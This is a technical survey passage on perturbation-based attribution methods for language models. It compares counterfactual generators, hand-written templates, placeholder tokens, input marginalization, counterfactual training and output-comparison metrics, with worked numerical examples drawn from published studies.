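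Polyjuice's output needs filtering because some combinations of codes and blanks produce nonsense. Wu and colleagues discarded any output whose log-probability under ordinary GPT-2 was more than 10 points below the original's. If the logarithms are natural, this loose limit allows sentences up to about 22,000 times less probable than the original. Crowd workers judged 76% to 86% of the outputs fluent, depending on the dataset. Wu and colleagues recommend stricter limits when nobody will check the results, although these also remove some surprising but fluent changes.

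The training pairs are another limitation. *TIGTEC* (2023), which introduces a later method for finding text changes that alter a classifier's answer, points out that many tasks have no example pairs to train on. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs made some changes more likely than others, slightly favouring negative words in some contexts. If a tester averaged over Polyjuice's outputs, the scores would reflect this bias.

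### Lists and templates supplied by the tester

When the possible substitutes are easy to list, the tester can write them by hand. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes tools for this in Captum, Meta's library of explanation methods. Its example prompt is "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". Replacing only the token "Palm" would give a place name that probably doesn't exist in Florida, so the tester turns the prompt into a template with slots for the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun.

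Each slot has an original value and a baseline, the text that replaces that value when the slot is "absent". The default baseline is an empty string, so deleting the name leaves a sentence without a subject. Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution*, a tutorial for the same tools, uses "Sarah", "Seattle", "WA", "doctor" and "Her" as baselines instead. Compared with "Seattle", "Palm Coast" made "playing golf" more likely and "hiking" less likely. The drop for "hiking" may be due as much to Seattle's reputation as to Palm Coast's.

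The slots aren't independent. Five slots that can each hold the original or the baseline give 32 possible prompts, and 24 of them contain a mismatch such as "Sarah" with "His" or "Seattle, FL". Exact Shapley values use all 32. Captum therefore lets the tester group slots so that they change together. Grouping the name with the pronoun and the city with the state leaves three units and eight prompts, all of them consistent.

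When a slot has several baselines, a tester needs to pair the values as well as group them. If the city can become Seattle or Boston and the tool draws the state separately, the result may be "Boston, WA". The tutorial prevents this by listing the baselines in pairs, Seattle with WA and Boston with MA. The tester still needs the groups to ensure that a new value never appears beside an old one.

The tutorial's lists contain four pairs of name and pronoun, two pairs of city and state, and five occupations, which allow 40 sets of baselines. The tutorial averages over only three random draws, so the scores can vary noticeably between runs. Lists written by hand can also contain mistakes. For example, one of the name and pronoun pairs has "her" in lower case, although the pronoun begins a sentence.

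When a name and pronoun are grouped, they get only one score. Miglani and colleagues scored them separately in one experiment and found that "Dave" and "His" each made golfing more likely and cooking less likely. But because the two words were treated separately, some of the prompts behind those scores probably combined a woman's name with "His".

### Instructions to a large language model

Templates only work for texts that share a structure. For ordinary prose, a tester can tell a large language model what to change and what to leave alone, as in the gender swaps on medical posts. The instruction can also describe changes that have no control code, such as making a request more urgent without changing the facts. However, nothing guarantees that the model will follow the instruction.

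Simple rules can reject some of the failures. *RARE* (2026), which tests a method for steering what language models write, needed five different wordings of each of 200 factual prompts. Each wording had to name the subject and stop just before the answer. The researchers rejected any that left out the subject, contained either of two possible answers or repeated another wording, and generated new ones until they had five. These rules are exact and take little compute, but they only compare strings of text. They would not catch a rewrite that changed "was born in" to "lived in", even though the instructions told the model to keep the relation the same.

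### Detecting bad substitutes

In the text "My sister is a vet in Leeds. She mostly treats horses", a generator asked to replace "a vet in Leeds" may return the same phrase. A string comparison that ignores capitals and spaces detects this, but detecting a paraphrase such as "a veterinary surgeon in Leeds" requires comparing meanings. Restoring the original pulls the measured effect towards zero. If the original comes back in 60% of the draws and every other substitute lowers the score by 0.5, the average drop is 0.2. This average correctly measures the effect of using whatever would usually fill the gap, but it is misleading as a measure of what happens when the phrase changes. Alibi does not exclude the original word, and it records the word as replaced even when the same word returns.

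A generator that writes out the whole text may also change words outside the chosen span, such as "horses" to "cattle". A program can find these changes by aligning the new text with the original and listing every insertion, deletion and replacement outside the span. It's safer to ask for the substitute alone and have a program insert it, but then the rest of the text can't be adjusted to fit. If "My brothers" replaces "My sister", for example, "is" and "She" also have to change.

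A grammar checker should catch "My brothers is". The wrong pronoun is harder to catch, because "She" could refer to someone else and its sentence is grammatical. A program that links pronouns to the people they refer to can flag the mismatch. A fluency filter may not, since one odd pronoun in a long passage can lower the score by much less than the 10 points that Wu and colleagues allowed. If the tester can list the dependent words in advance, changing them together prevents the error.

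The substitute may also contradict the rest of the passage, as when "My sister has never worked with animals" replaces the first sentence. To detect this, a tester can pair the new sentence with each unchanged sentence and run a natural language inference model, which classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

Inference models have weaknesses too. In Polyjuice, Wu and colleagues took 895 sentence pairs that an inference model had correctly labelled as neutral and added negations to the second sentence. Adding "not" or "n't" changed the label to contradiction about 43% of the time, but replacing a word such as "the" with "no" did so 92.8% of the time. Wu and colleagues say that some of these changes were correct but many weren't. For example, one premise described a woman holding a baby by a window. The model labelled "No woman is looking out the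 window" as a contradiction, although the premise doesn't specify where she is looking. A filter based on this model would throw out many acceptable substitutes because they contain "no".

Markers left in the generated text are easier to find. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) used Polyjuice to change references to sensitive attributes such as religion or gender, and some outputs contained the words "BLANK" and "EMPTY". The researchers deleted these words, which can leave a sentence incomplete. They generated 16 candidates for each text, kept the best one after filtering, and tried up to five more times if none was valid.

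Even a rewrite that passes every check may differ from the original in tone or length. Some testers therefore rewrite the text a second time to restore the original attribute, then compare the two rewrites so that these side effects largely cancel.

### How well large language models make targeted edits

*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to insert flaws into research papers, and tested whether automatic reviewers noticed them. Human annotators checked 92 of the edits, from ten papers, and found that 90.2% damaged the paper's reasoning as intended, 91.3% were plausible and 79.4% were minimal.

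Some edits may have had more than one fault, so the share that met all three standards could be anywhere from 61% to 79%. The most common fault was changing too much. About 10% of the edits left the reasoning sound, so even a perfect reviewer would have appeared to miss some flaws. The researchers accepted this error and compared the results with those for harmless edits, such as changing American spelling to British. They checked the harmless edits less thoroughly, with one author reading ten of each type.

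In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, ranging from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Each model labelled a text, edited it as little as possible so that the model's own label would change, and then labelled the edited version. The texts were film reviews, rated positive or negative, and sentence pairs for natural language inference.

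Model size mattered most. Each doubling in size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the flip rate, so an 8-billion-parameter model would have a flip rate 36 points higher than a 1-billion-parameter model if the trend held evenly. The correlation between size and flip rate was 0.87.

Kalyvas and colleagues also measured the share of a model's edits that fell inside passages human annotators had marked as evidence for the correct label. If the annotators marked only "dull" in "a dull film", and a model wrote "a gripping movie", one of its two edits would count, for a score of 0.5. This share also rose with model size, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation between size and closeness to the original was only 0.32, so the larger models did better mainly at choosing what to change, and much less at keeping the changes small.

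When the models first had to name the key words behind their label and then edit those words, the edits were smaller and fell more often on the human evidence, but they changed the label less often. An edit can therefore look well chosen to a human reader and still miss what the model's answer depends on. Labelling and editing in one conversation gave the highest flip rate in 12 of 20 combinations of model and task.

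The flip rate in this experiment depends on both editing and labeling ability, because the same model did both tasks. A failed flip could mean that the model edited the text badly or that it misread a good edit. In a replacement test, the rewrite usually comes from a separate model, and the tester wants to know whether that model made the requested change, regardless of how the tested model responds. The annotators' check of 92 edits comes closer to measuring this. Both experiments used models from 2024. The effect of model size suggests that stronger models would make fewer of these errors, but neither experiment measured how many would remain.

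## Placeholders compared with likely substitutes

A tester may want to know what a model would do without a word. Language models usually have no input that means "nothing here", so the tester has to delete the word or replace it with a placeholder, an uninformative filler. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) calls this approach occlusion. The tester can instead try many words that could plausibly fill the gap and average the results. Researchers disagree about whether averaging gives better scores.

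### Deletion, filler tokens, zero vectors and attention masking

The table shows four ways to remove "not" from "The movie was not great".

| Method | What the model receives | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The movie was great", with "great" one position earlier | Text only |
| Filler token | A mask token or an unknown-word token where "not" was | Text only, if the model accepts the token |
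| Zero vector | A list of zeros in place of the embedding of "not" | Model internals |
| Attention masking | The full sentence, but no token can use information from "not" | Model internals |

In models such as BERT and GPT, attention gives each token a weighted mixture of information from the tokens available to it. If the weights on three tokens are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the first sets its weight to 0 and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4. Unlike deleting a word, masking it keeps the remaining words in their original positions.

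The term "zero erasure" can be confusing. Kim and colleagues use it for inserting BERT's padding token, which is number 0 in the model's vocabulary. That token has its own embedding, so inserting it differs from replacing an embedding with zeros, and results for one method may not apply to the other.

### The out-of-distribution objection

All four methods can produce out-of-distribution inputs, so the output may change because the text is odd, even if the missing word was unimportant. In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt (2020) imagine a sentiment classifier that rates every ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly rates "It's a masterpiece" as positive, but deleting almost any word makes the sentence ungrammatical and the rating negative. The importance scores would therefore reflect the classifier's response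 to bad grammar, and almost every word would look important in a positive review but almost none would in a negative one.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that, for a given trained model, replacing the word clearly caused the output to change. They think the usual objection, that nobody can tell whether lost information or odd text caused the change, is incomplete. Training on such texts might have led to a different response, but it would also have produced a different model.

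People expect a word's score to reflect what the model learned about that word from its training data. Hase and colleagues object that, on unfamiliar inputs, the model's output also depends on things that have little to do with the data, such as the network's random starting values and the settings its designers chose. They call such scores "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because the scores convey different information from what people expect.

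They give the example of a version of BERT trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word leaves just the mask token, which had no label in the classifier's training data. Every score is therefore the output for a word minus the output for the mask token, which is the same for every word and was not learned from labeled examples. The figures below are invented and describe two classifiers that differ only in their random starting values and agree on both words.

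| Word | Probability of "positive", both classifiers | Score if the mask token gets 0.90 | Score if the mask token gets 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| decent | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.50 |

"Decent" counts against a positive rating in the first classifier and in favour of it in the second, although both treat the word identically. In this simple case the ranking of the words stays the same, because the tester subtracts the same number from each. In longer texts, each masked version has its own output, so the ranking can change too. The example shows how chance can affect the scores, but not how large the effect is for ordinary texts.

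### Input marginalization

Kim and colleagues tried to avoid odd inputs by averaging over likely words, a method they call input marginalization. Let x₋ᵢ be the text with token i hidden, x̃ᵢ a token that could fill the gap, and y the model's answer. The probability of y given only the visible text is the sum, over all possible fillings, of the probability that the filling and the answer occur together:

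p(y | x₋ᵢ) = Σ p(y, x̃ᵢ | x₋ᵢ)

Each of these joint probabilities is the probability of the filling multiplied by the probability of the answer given that filling:

p(y | x₋ᵢ) = Σ p(y | x̃ᵢ, x₋ᵢ) · p(x̃ᵢ | x₋ᵢ)

The first factor comes from running the tested model on the text with x̃ᵢ in the gap. The second comes from a masked language model, in this case BERT. The attribution score compares the result with the output for the original text x, on the log-odds scale:

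score = log₂ odds(p(y | x)) − log₂ odds(p(y | x₋ᵢ))

Suppose a tester hides "great" in "The movie was great" and only four words can fill the gap. The numbers are invented.

| Filling | Likelihood from BERT | Probability of "positive" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.380 |
| great | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.294 |
| bad | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| long | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.040 |

The products add up to 0.722. Hiding "great" therefore lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.722, a fall of 0.258, or 4.24 on the log-odds scale. The fillings include the original word, as the formula requires.

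BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so the full sum takes that many runs of the tested model for each position. Kim and colleagues kept only tokens with a likelihood above 10⁻⁵ and divided the sum by their total likelihood. This left 791 tokens on average, and the scores correlated at 0.9999 with those from the full sum. A cut-off of 10⁻³ left 33 tokens, with a correlation of 0.993.

The method can also score two tokens together, using autoregressive filling. This multiplies the number of runs, so two positions with 791 candidates each would need about 626,000 runs.

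The formula is exact only if BERT's likelihoods match the kind of text the tester is studying. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the score of "film" in one positive review fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" fell from 0.631 to 0.321. Neither word helps much in judging whether a review is positive, so the lower scores are more plausible. The tested classifier was the same in both cases, so part of each original score came from the choice of generator.

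### Resampling and sensitivity

Harbecke and Alt proposed nearly the same average in the same year. They draw 100 words per position from BERT instead of working through a list, and subtract probabilities instead of log-odds. One of their examples is "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which RoBERTa correctly classified as negative. Some of BERT's substitutes for "forced" had very different effects on the probability of "negative".

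| Substitute for "forced" | Times drawn | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| familiar | 9 | 1 |
| warm | 4 | 0.0007 |
| cold | 3 | 1 |
| beautiful | 2 | 0.00014 |
| bold | 2 | 0.63 |

The averaging method gave "forced" a high score, but deletion, the unknown-word token and the three gradient methods in the comparison did not. When "forced" was deleted, "condescending" was probably enough to keep the rating negative, whereas replacing "forced" with a word like "warm" adds positive evidence that outweighs "condescending". The averaging method therefore measures something slightly different from deletion, namely what "forced" contributes compared with the words that might have been there, some of which are positive.

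Harbecke and Alt also calculate the standard deviation of the model's outputs, which measures how much they vary with the word in a given position, regardless of the original word. The highest value in the "forced" sentence was 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5 for numbers between 0 and 1. A position can have a high standard deviation even if its original word has a low score, for example when that word produces an output close to the average.

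The resampling scores agreed only moderately with the placeholder scores across three tasks. Their correlation with deletion scores was 0.60 for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for sentiment and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The low correlation for grammar makes sense because deleting a word often changes the correct answer, while a likely substitute usually leaves the sentence grammatical. The choice of method therefore matters, but these correlations can't establish which method is right.

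### Measuring the quality of the scores

Kim and colleagues tested their scores by replacing tokens in a review with words drawn from BERT, starting with the highest-scoring tokens, until they had replaced 20% of the text. If the scores are right, the probability of the original answer should fall quickly, so the area under the curve of probability against tokens replaced should be small. The average area over 700 film reviews was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for the unknown-word token and 0.528 for zero erasure.

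Another comparison used sentiment labels that human annotators had given to individual words. Across 500 texts, words labelled neutral had an average score of 0.053 with marginalization and 0.175 with zero erasure. In a comparison of 100 sentences, 72% of the positive words were among the ten highest-scoring words with marginalization, compared with 64% with zero erasure.

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) reproduced marginalization's advantage in the area measure but argued that the measure favours the method, because marginalization uses BERT to choose the important words and the test then uses BERT to replace them. They ran the test again, deleting the words instead of replacing them, and added deletion to the scoring methods. The areas for film reviews are below, and lower is better.

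| How the scores were made | Test replaces words using BERT | Test deletes words |
|---|---|---|
| Input marginalization | 0.492 | 0.473 |
| Padding token | 0.497 | 0.437 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.505 | 0.446 |
| Deletion | 0.507 | 0.424 |

Marginalization is best in one column and worst in the other, and deletion does the opposite. Each method does best when the test removes words the same way the method does, so the two columns can't show which method explains the classifier better.

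Pham and colleagues argue that sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two widely used quality measures, have the same bias. Let f be the probability of the model's original answer. For a chosen set of words that an explanation presents as important,

sufficiency = f(original text) − f(text with only the chosen words kept)

comprehensiveness = f(original text) − f(text with only the chosen words removed)

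Suppose a model rates "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" as positive with probability 0.90. If the probability is 0.85 when only "superb" remains, the drop of 0.05 is the word's sufficiency. A low value is good because it means the word is nearly enough on its own. If the probability is 0.30 when only "superb" is removed, the drop of 0.60 is the word's comprehensiveness. A high value is good because it means the other words provide little evidence for a positive rating. Both measures require removing words, so the tester must still choose how to remove them.

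Pham and colleagues used a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They removed the highest-scoring words from every review, trained new classifiers on what was left and measured their accuracy. Because these classifiers were trained on reviews with gaps, low accuracy is better evidence that the missing words were informative than it would be with classifiers trained on complete reviews. Removing 10% of the words lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 74.6% with the deletion scores, to 76.2% with marginalization and to 89.2% with words chosen at random.

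The gap between 74.6% and 76.2% was the only statistically significant one among six comparisons. The results therefore support the conclusion that Pham and colleagues stress, that there is no evidence marginalization is better, but they don't show that deletion is better. ROAR is also weaker evidence about the original classifier than it seems, because it measures what new classifiers can learn from the remaining words.

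Deletion also agreed better with human judgements. On long reading comprehension texts, deletion scores recovered 29% of the words that annotators considered important, while marginalization recovered 6%. This is evidence of how reasonable the explanations look to people, not of how faithful they are to the model, which can rely on words that no human would choose.

Pham and colleagues also replaced the last layer of each classifier with random values, which should change the scores a great deal. In film reviews, 71% of the deletion scores changed sign, compared with 62% of the marginalization scores. The average change in size was also smaller for marginalization, at 0.31 compared with 0.46. These smaller changes show that the marginalization scores depended partly on something other than the classifier.

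### Why predictable words get low scores

As with generators that restore the original phrase, the likely cause is that the original word is among its own substitutes. If BERT gives the original word a likelihood of q, the drop in probability is

drop = (1 − q) × (original probability − average probability under other words)

Suppose the classifier gives an answer a probability of 0.95 with the original word and 0.20 on average with other words. The difference of 0.75, which is the same in both rows below, shows that the word matters.

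| Likelihood of the original word | Average over all words | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.9275 | 0.0225 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.275 | 0.675 |

The second drop is 30 times the first, although the classifier behaves the same way in both cases. On the log-odds scale, the scores are 0.57 and 5.65, so the ratio is still about 10.

Pham and colleagues found this in a sentence about people who "prepare hot air balloons for takeoff". The classifier had to recognize that it contradicted a sentence about people preparing cars for racing. BERT gave "hot" a likelihood of 0.9997 and "air" 0.9877, so both words had scores near zero. The scores stayed near zero when the researchers randomized the classifier three times.

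Such words are common. BERT's first choice was the original word 49% of the time in film reviews, 59% in sentence pairs and 65% in the reading comprehension texts. When it was right, the word's average likelihood was between 0.81 and 0.86. Pham and colleagues conclude that a likelihood of 0.81 limits a word's score to 0.19. That limit applies to the drop in probability, but not to the log-odds scores the method reports. If the original probability is 0.999 and substituting any other word reduces it to 0, a likelihood of 0.81 gives a drop of 0.19 in probability but 7.9 in log-odds. The problem is severe mainly when the likelihood is very close to 1.

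This also weakens the result for neutral words. Many neutral words, such as "of" and "the", are easy to predict, so their marginalization scores would be low even if the classifier misused them. The average of 0.053 could reflect a better method, more predictable words or both.

The tester could exclude the original word and average over the other substitutes. In the example above, the drop would then be 0.75 in both rows. But without "hot", BERT's next prediction for the balloon sentence is "compressed", with a likelihood of 0.0001. Pham and colleagues point out that such substitutes would bring back the unnatural texts the method was meant to avoid.

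Whether a score near zero is a mistake depends on what the tester wants to measure. Harbecke and Alt interpret their version of the score as the value of the information a word adds for the model. By that standard, "hot" should score low, because the rest of the sentence makes it easy to predict. But a tester who wants to know whether the classifier uses "hot" needs a score that doesn't depend on how easily BERT can guess the word.

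### Removing one word or many

Deletion may do well in these tests because removing one word barely affects the classifiers. Pham and colleagues compared how many percentage points accuracy fell when they removed one word and when they removed about half the text, the average amount LIME removes.

| Change to the text | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one token | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
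| Replace one token using BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| Delete many tokens, as in LIME | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

If deleting a single word seldom changes the answer, natural substitutes have little distortion to correct. They can help more when half the words are missing. Pham and colleagues built a version of LIME that filled the gaps with BERT's most likely words. When they removed the 20% of words with the highest scores and retrained, accuracy was 72.2%, compared with 75.3% for ordinary LIME (lower is better). The new version did better at all three removal levels and with each of three ways of removing words, although some of the differences were tiny. Its scores agreed slightly less well with the words that people had highlighted.

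This suggests using deletion for leave-one-out scores on classifiers like these, and likely substitutes for methods that remove many words at once. However, Pham and colleagues averaged over BERT's ten most likely tokens to save time. The resulting scores correlated with the original method's at only 0.72 on average, although both versions did about equally well on the area measures. The advice also doesn't cover words like "not", whose deletion reverses the meaning.

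### Five replacement methods compared

Hase and colleagues measured how much different replacement methods disturb a model when many words are missing. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, with different random seeds, on film reviews and on sentence pairs. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the drop in accuracy. Because the amount of text removed was the same for every method, they took a smaller drop as a sign that the inputs were less out-of-distribution.

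The five methods were attention masking, the mask token, deletion, zero vectors and marginalization over words from BERT or RoBERTa. Attention masking and the mask token did best. The better one's largest lead over the third-best method was between 1.6 and 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT on film reviews. Marginalization was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

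The mask token's success is surprising because Kim and colleagues had left it out of their comparison as obviously out-of-distribution, since it never appears when a classifier is trained. It may have worked because BERT and RoBERTa had already learned from masked text before they were trained as classifiers.

Accuracy is a questionable measure for marginalization, because a substituted word can add evidence against the original answer. If "bad" replaces "great" in "The movie was great", a good classifier should output "negative", but that output counts as an error. A mask token adds no such evidence, so the classifier can still base its answer on the rest of the review.

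Averaging would solve this problem if BERT's likelihoods and the classifier's probabilities were both exactly right, because the average over all fillings would then be the best possible guess about the original label. But when 80% of a review is missing, BERT has to fill in most of it from very little context. Hase and colleagues used only ten samples, although larger numbers did no better in their preliminary tests. Kim and colleagues had stopped at 20% in their test because they expected BERT's predictions to get worse with more gaps. Marginalization's low accuracy therefore reflects both the generator's quality and the tested model's response.

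The comparison also gave the other four methods an advantage over marginalization. For each text, Hase and colleagues ran those four on ten random choices of missing tokens and took the majority answer, but they ran marginalization on only one choice because it requires more computation. If each run were right 70% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of ten would be right about 90% of the time, with ties broken at random. The real benefit was probably smaller, since all ten runs used the same text, but it could account for much of the gap. The result is good evidence for preferring mask tokens to zero vectors in BERT-type models, but much weaker evidence against likely substitutes.

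### Preparing the model for missing words

Hase and colleagues recommend changing the model instead of the placeholder. During training, they add a second copy of each text with a random 50% to 95% of its tokens removed and the same label as the original. They call this counterfactual training. The model then learns from texts with gaps, so its output on them should depend more on the data and less on chance.

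The training improved accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between placeholders. But it lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, with drops ranging from almost nothing to 1.5 points.

Explanations often looked worse after this training. In one test, Hase and colleagues tried many random sets of words for each text and kept the one with the best sufficiency. On sentence pairs, the average sufficiency of these sets was −1.5 percentage points for ordinary models and 15.4 for retrained ones. A negative value means the model was more confident with most of the words missing than with the full text. The researchers argue that on unfamiliar inputs it is easy to find a set of words that pushes the model's confidence close to 0 or 1. Good values for ordinary models may therefore come partly from erratic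 behaviour.

The drawback of counterfactual training is that the scores describe the retrained model. A company that wants to explain a system already in use would first have to replace it with the retrained version, and a customer who can only send text to a model can't retrain it.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a correction that takes less computation. They observe that placeholders can push a model's answers in a consistent direction. In one of their examples, an image classifier correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but answered "healthy" after they blacked out irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. They measure this missingness bias by comparing how often the model gives each answer on complete and incomplete inputs.

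Their method, MCal, takes the model's raw scores for the possible answers, written as a list z, and adjusts them:

corrected scores = Wz + b

W is a table of numbers and b is a list, and both are fitted so that the corrected answers on incomplete inputs match the model's answers on the complete ones as closely as possible. With four possible answers, there are only 20 numbers to learn, and the model doesn't change. The text experiments used medical exam questions and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with words replaced by the string "UNKWORDS". Separate corrections for different shares of missing words reduced the bias more than a single correction did.

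MCal can correct a consistent bias toward one answer, such as choosing answer B too often whenever words are missing. It has too few numbers to correct errors that vary from text to text. The bias measure can miss such errors too. For example, it would show no bias for a classifier that gives each of two answers half the time on complete texts and guesses at random on incomplete ones. The correction may also remove real effects, because it pushes predictions toward the original answer even when the missing words were the evidence for it.

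### Placeholders in GPT-type models

Most of these comparisons used BERT-type classifiers. GPT-type models aren't trained on masked text, so a mask token has no learned meaning for them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) contrasts GPT-type models with diffusion language models, which learn to treat the mask token as "no information at this position". This makes the mask a reasonable neutral input for a diffusion model. Zero vectors and padding tokens are out-of-distribution for a GPT-type model.

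Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested how unusual different replacements are for Gemma-2b, a small GPT-type model. They used one version with extra training to classify film reviews and a general version trained to follow instructions. They replaced 10% to 50% of the words in 200 reviews, starting with those that an attribution method ranked as most important. A text counted as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original reviews. The table gives the share of such texts, with the range across three attribution methods.

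| Replacement | Version trained on film reviews | General version |
|---|---|---|
| Words written by another language model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Attention masking | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97–100% |

For the general version, the placeholders that worked well with BERT were among the most unusual inputs. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute the low figures in the other column to the extra training, which made the model less sensitive to damaged text. The figures could also mean that the model had become worse at judging how likely a text is, in which case we could learn little from them about whether its answers were reliable.

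An unknown-word token almost guarantees that a text will be unlikely, but a text can be unlikely without making the scores wrong. Ranking attribution methods by how few words had to change before the answer changed gives more direct evidence. For the general version, three different models that write replacement words produced similar rankings, while the rankings from deletion and the placeholders agreed poorly with one another. Two testers who used different placeholders could therefore choose different attribution methods.

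The similar rankings don't prove that the substitutes are neutral. All three models that wrote the substitutes had the same kind of training. Each received a target label and wrote words meant to change the answer to that label, whereas input marginalization uses whatever words are likely. A tester can also use marginalization with a GPT-type model, because a separate masked model can propose the words, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh didn't include it in their comparison.

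## Scoring the parts of a prompt when the output is text

The comparisons of placeholders used models that chose from a short list of answers, such as "positive" and "negative", so the tester could always track the probability of one answer. A model that continues a story or summarizes an article has no such list, so the tester first has to decide which number to take from the output. Different numbers can make different parts of the prompt look important.

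### Five ways to compare outputs

The simplest number to measure is the probability of the next token. If a prompt mentions a flight to Japan and ends with "I was staying in the capital", the tester can measure how far the probability of "Tokyo" falls when another word replaces "Japan". A longer output needs a separate set of scores for each token.

To get one set for the whole output, the tester can keep the original response fixed and measure how likely the model is to write it after each perturbed prompt. For a prompt x and a response of n tokens, the score is

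S(x) = (1/n) × Σ log p(token t of the response | x and the response up to t)

The tester supplies the response token by token, instead of having the model generate a new one, and records the probability of each token. Dividing by n makes long and short responses comparable, but it also shrinks the effect of a change in any single token. If a replacement makes one token ten times less likely and leaves the others alone, the score (using natural logarithms) falls by 1.15 for a two-token response but by only 0.05 for a 50-token one. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* that the tester may also need probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Some services return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, and after a damaging replacement, the tokens of the original response may no longer be among them.

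Another option is to compare all the next-token probabilities at once. The Hellinger distance between the original probabilities p and the new ones q is

H = (1/√2) × √( Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

The Hellinger distance is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common. Suppose the model originally gives "Tokyo" and "Kyoto" 0.5 each, and after a replacement it gives "Tokyo" and "Osaka" 0.5 each. The probability of "Tokyo" hasn't changed, but the Hellinger distance is 0.71. Zhao and Shan (2024) chose this distance to evaluate attribution scores in *ReAGent* because the probability of a particular token was too sensitive. That probability often fell almost to zero whichever parts of the input they disturbed, which made good and bad scores hard to tell apart.

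If the model returns only text, the tester has to compare the original output with the one from the perturbed prompt. A diagram by Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrates this with a question about where Beyoncé was born, which the model originally answers with "She was born and raised in Houston". When the perturbed context no longer mentions Houston, the answer becomes "Not in the context", and its similarity to the original is 0.01. When only the words "and raised" are missing from the context, the answer becomes "She was born in Houston", and the similarity is 0.4. A tester interested only in the birthplace would find 0.4 misleadingly low, because the city hasn't changed. Like the flip rate, text comparisons miss changes in probability that leave the wording the same.

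The tester can also measure the model's preference for one token over another. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, proposed scoring words by how much they favour the token the model chose over a named alternative. For tokens a and b, the effect of a replacement is

effect = log [p(a) / p(b)] on the original − log [p(a) / p(b)] on the perturbed text

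The invented figures below are for the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", which the model continues with "are". The last column uses base-2 logarithms.

| Replacement | Probability of "are" | Probability of "is" | Fall in "are" | Effect on the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.40 | 0.05 | | |
| "keys" by "key" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 6 |
| "cabinet" by "old" | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 0.396 | 0 |

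Replacing "cabinet" lowers the probability of "are" slightly more than replacing "keys" does, because "The keys to the old" needs a noun next, which makes every verb unlikely. Only "keys" affects the choice between "are" and "is". The contrastive score separates this effect from the general drop in the probability of verbs.

### How ReAGent scores a prompt

Zhao and Shan's method, ReAGent, scores each token of a prompt by its effect on one output token. It requires access to the model's probabilities but not to its internals. The procedure has six steps.

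1. Give every token in the prompt a random score.
2. Choose 30% of the tokens at random.
3. Replace them with tokens predicted by RoBERTa, the masked language model.
4. Run the tested model and measure the fall in the probability of the target token, Δp.
5. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens and lower those of the others, by an amount that depends on Δp.
6. Replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores. If the target is still among the model's three most likely next tokens, stop. Otherwise, return to step 2.

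The update in step 5 adds logit((1 + Δp)/2) to the running total of each replaced token and logit((1 − Δp)/2) to that of every other token, where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)). A softmax then turns the totals into positive scores that add up to 1. Suppose the target's probability falls by 0.6. Each replaced token gains logit(0.8) = 1.39, and every other token loses 1.39. If all the totals were equal before the update, each replaced token's score is now 16 times that of each other token.

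In a 36-token prompt, a round replaces about 11 tokens. If "Japan" is one of them and is the only one that matters, the other ten still get as much credit as "Japan" in that round, and they lose it only through later rounds that select different combinations. The stopping rule checks whether the highest-scoring 30% of tokens are enough to keep the target likely, but it doesn't check their order. Because the procedure is random, Zhao and Shan ran it three times and averaged the results.

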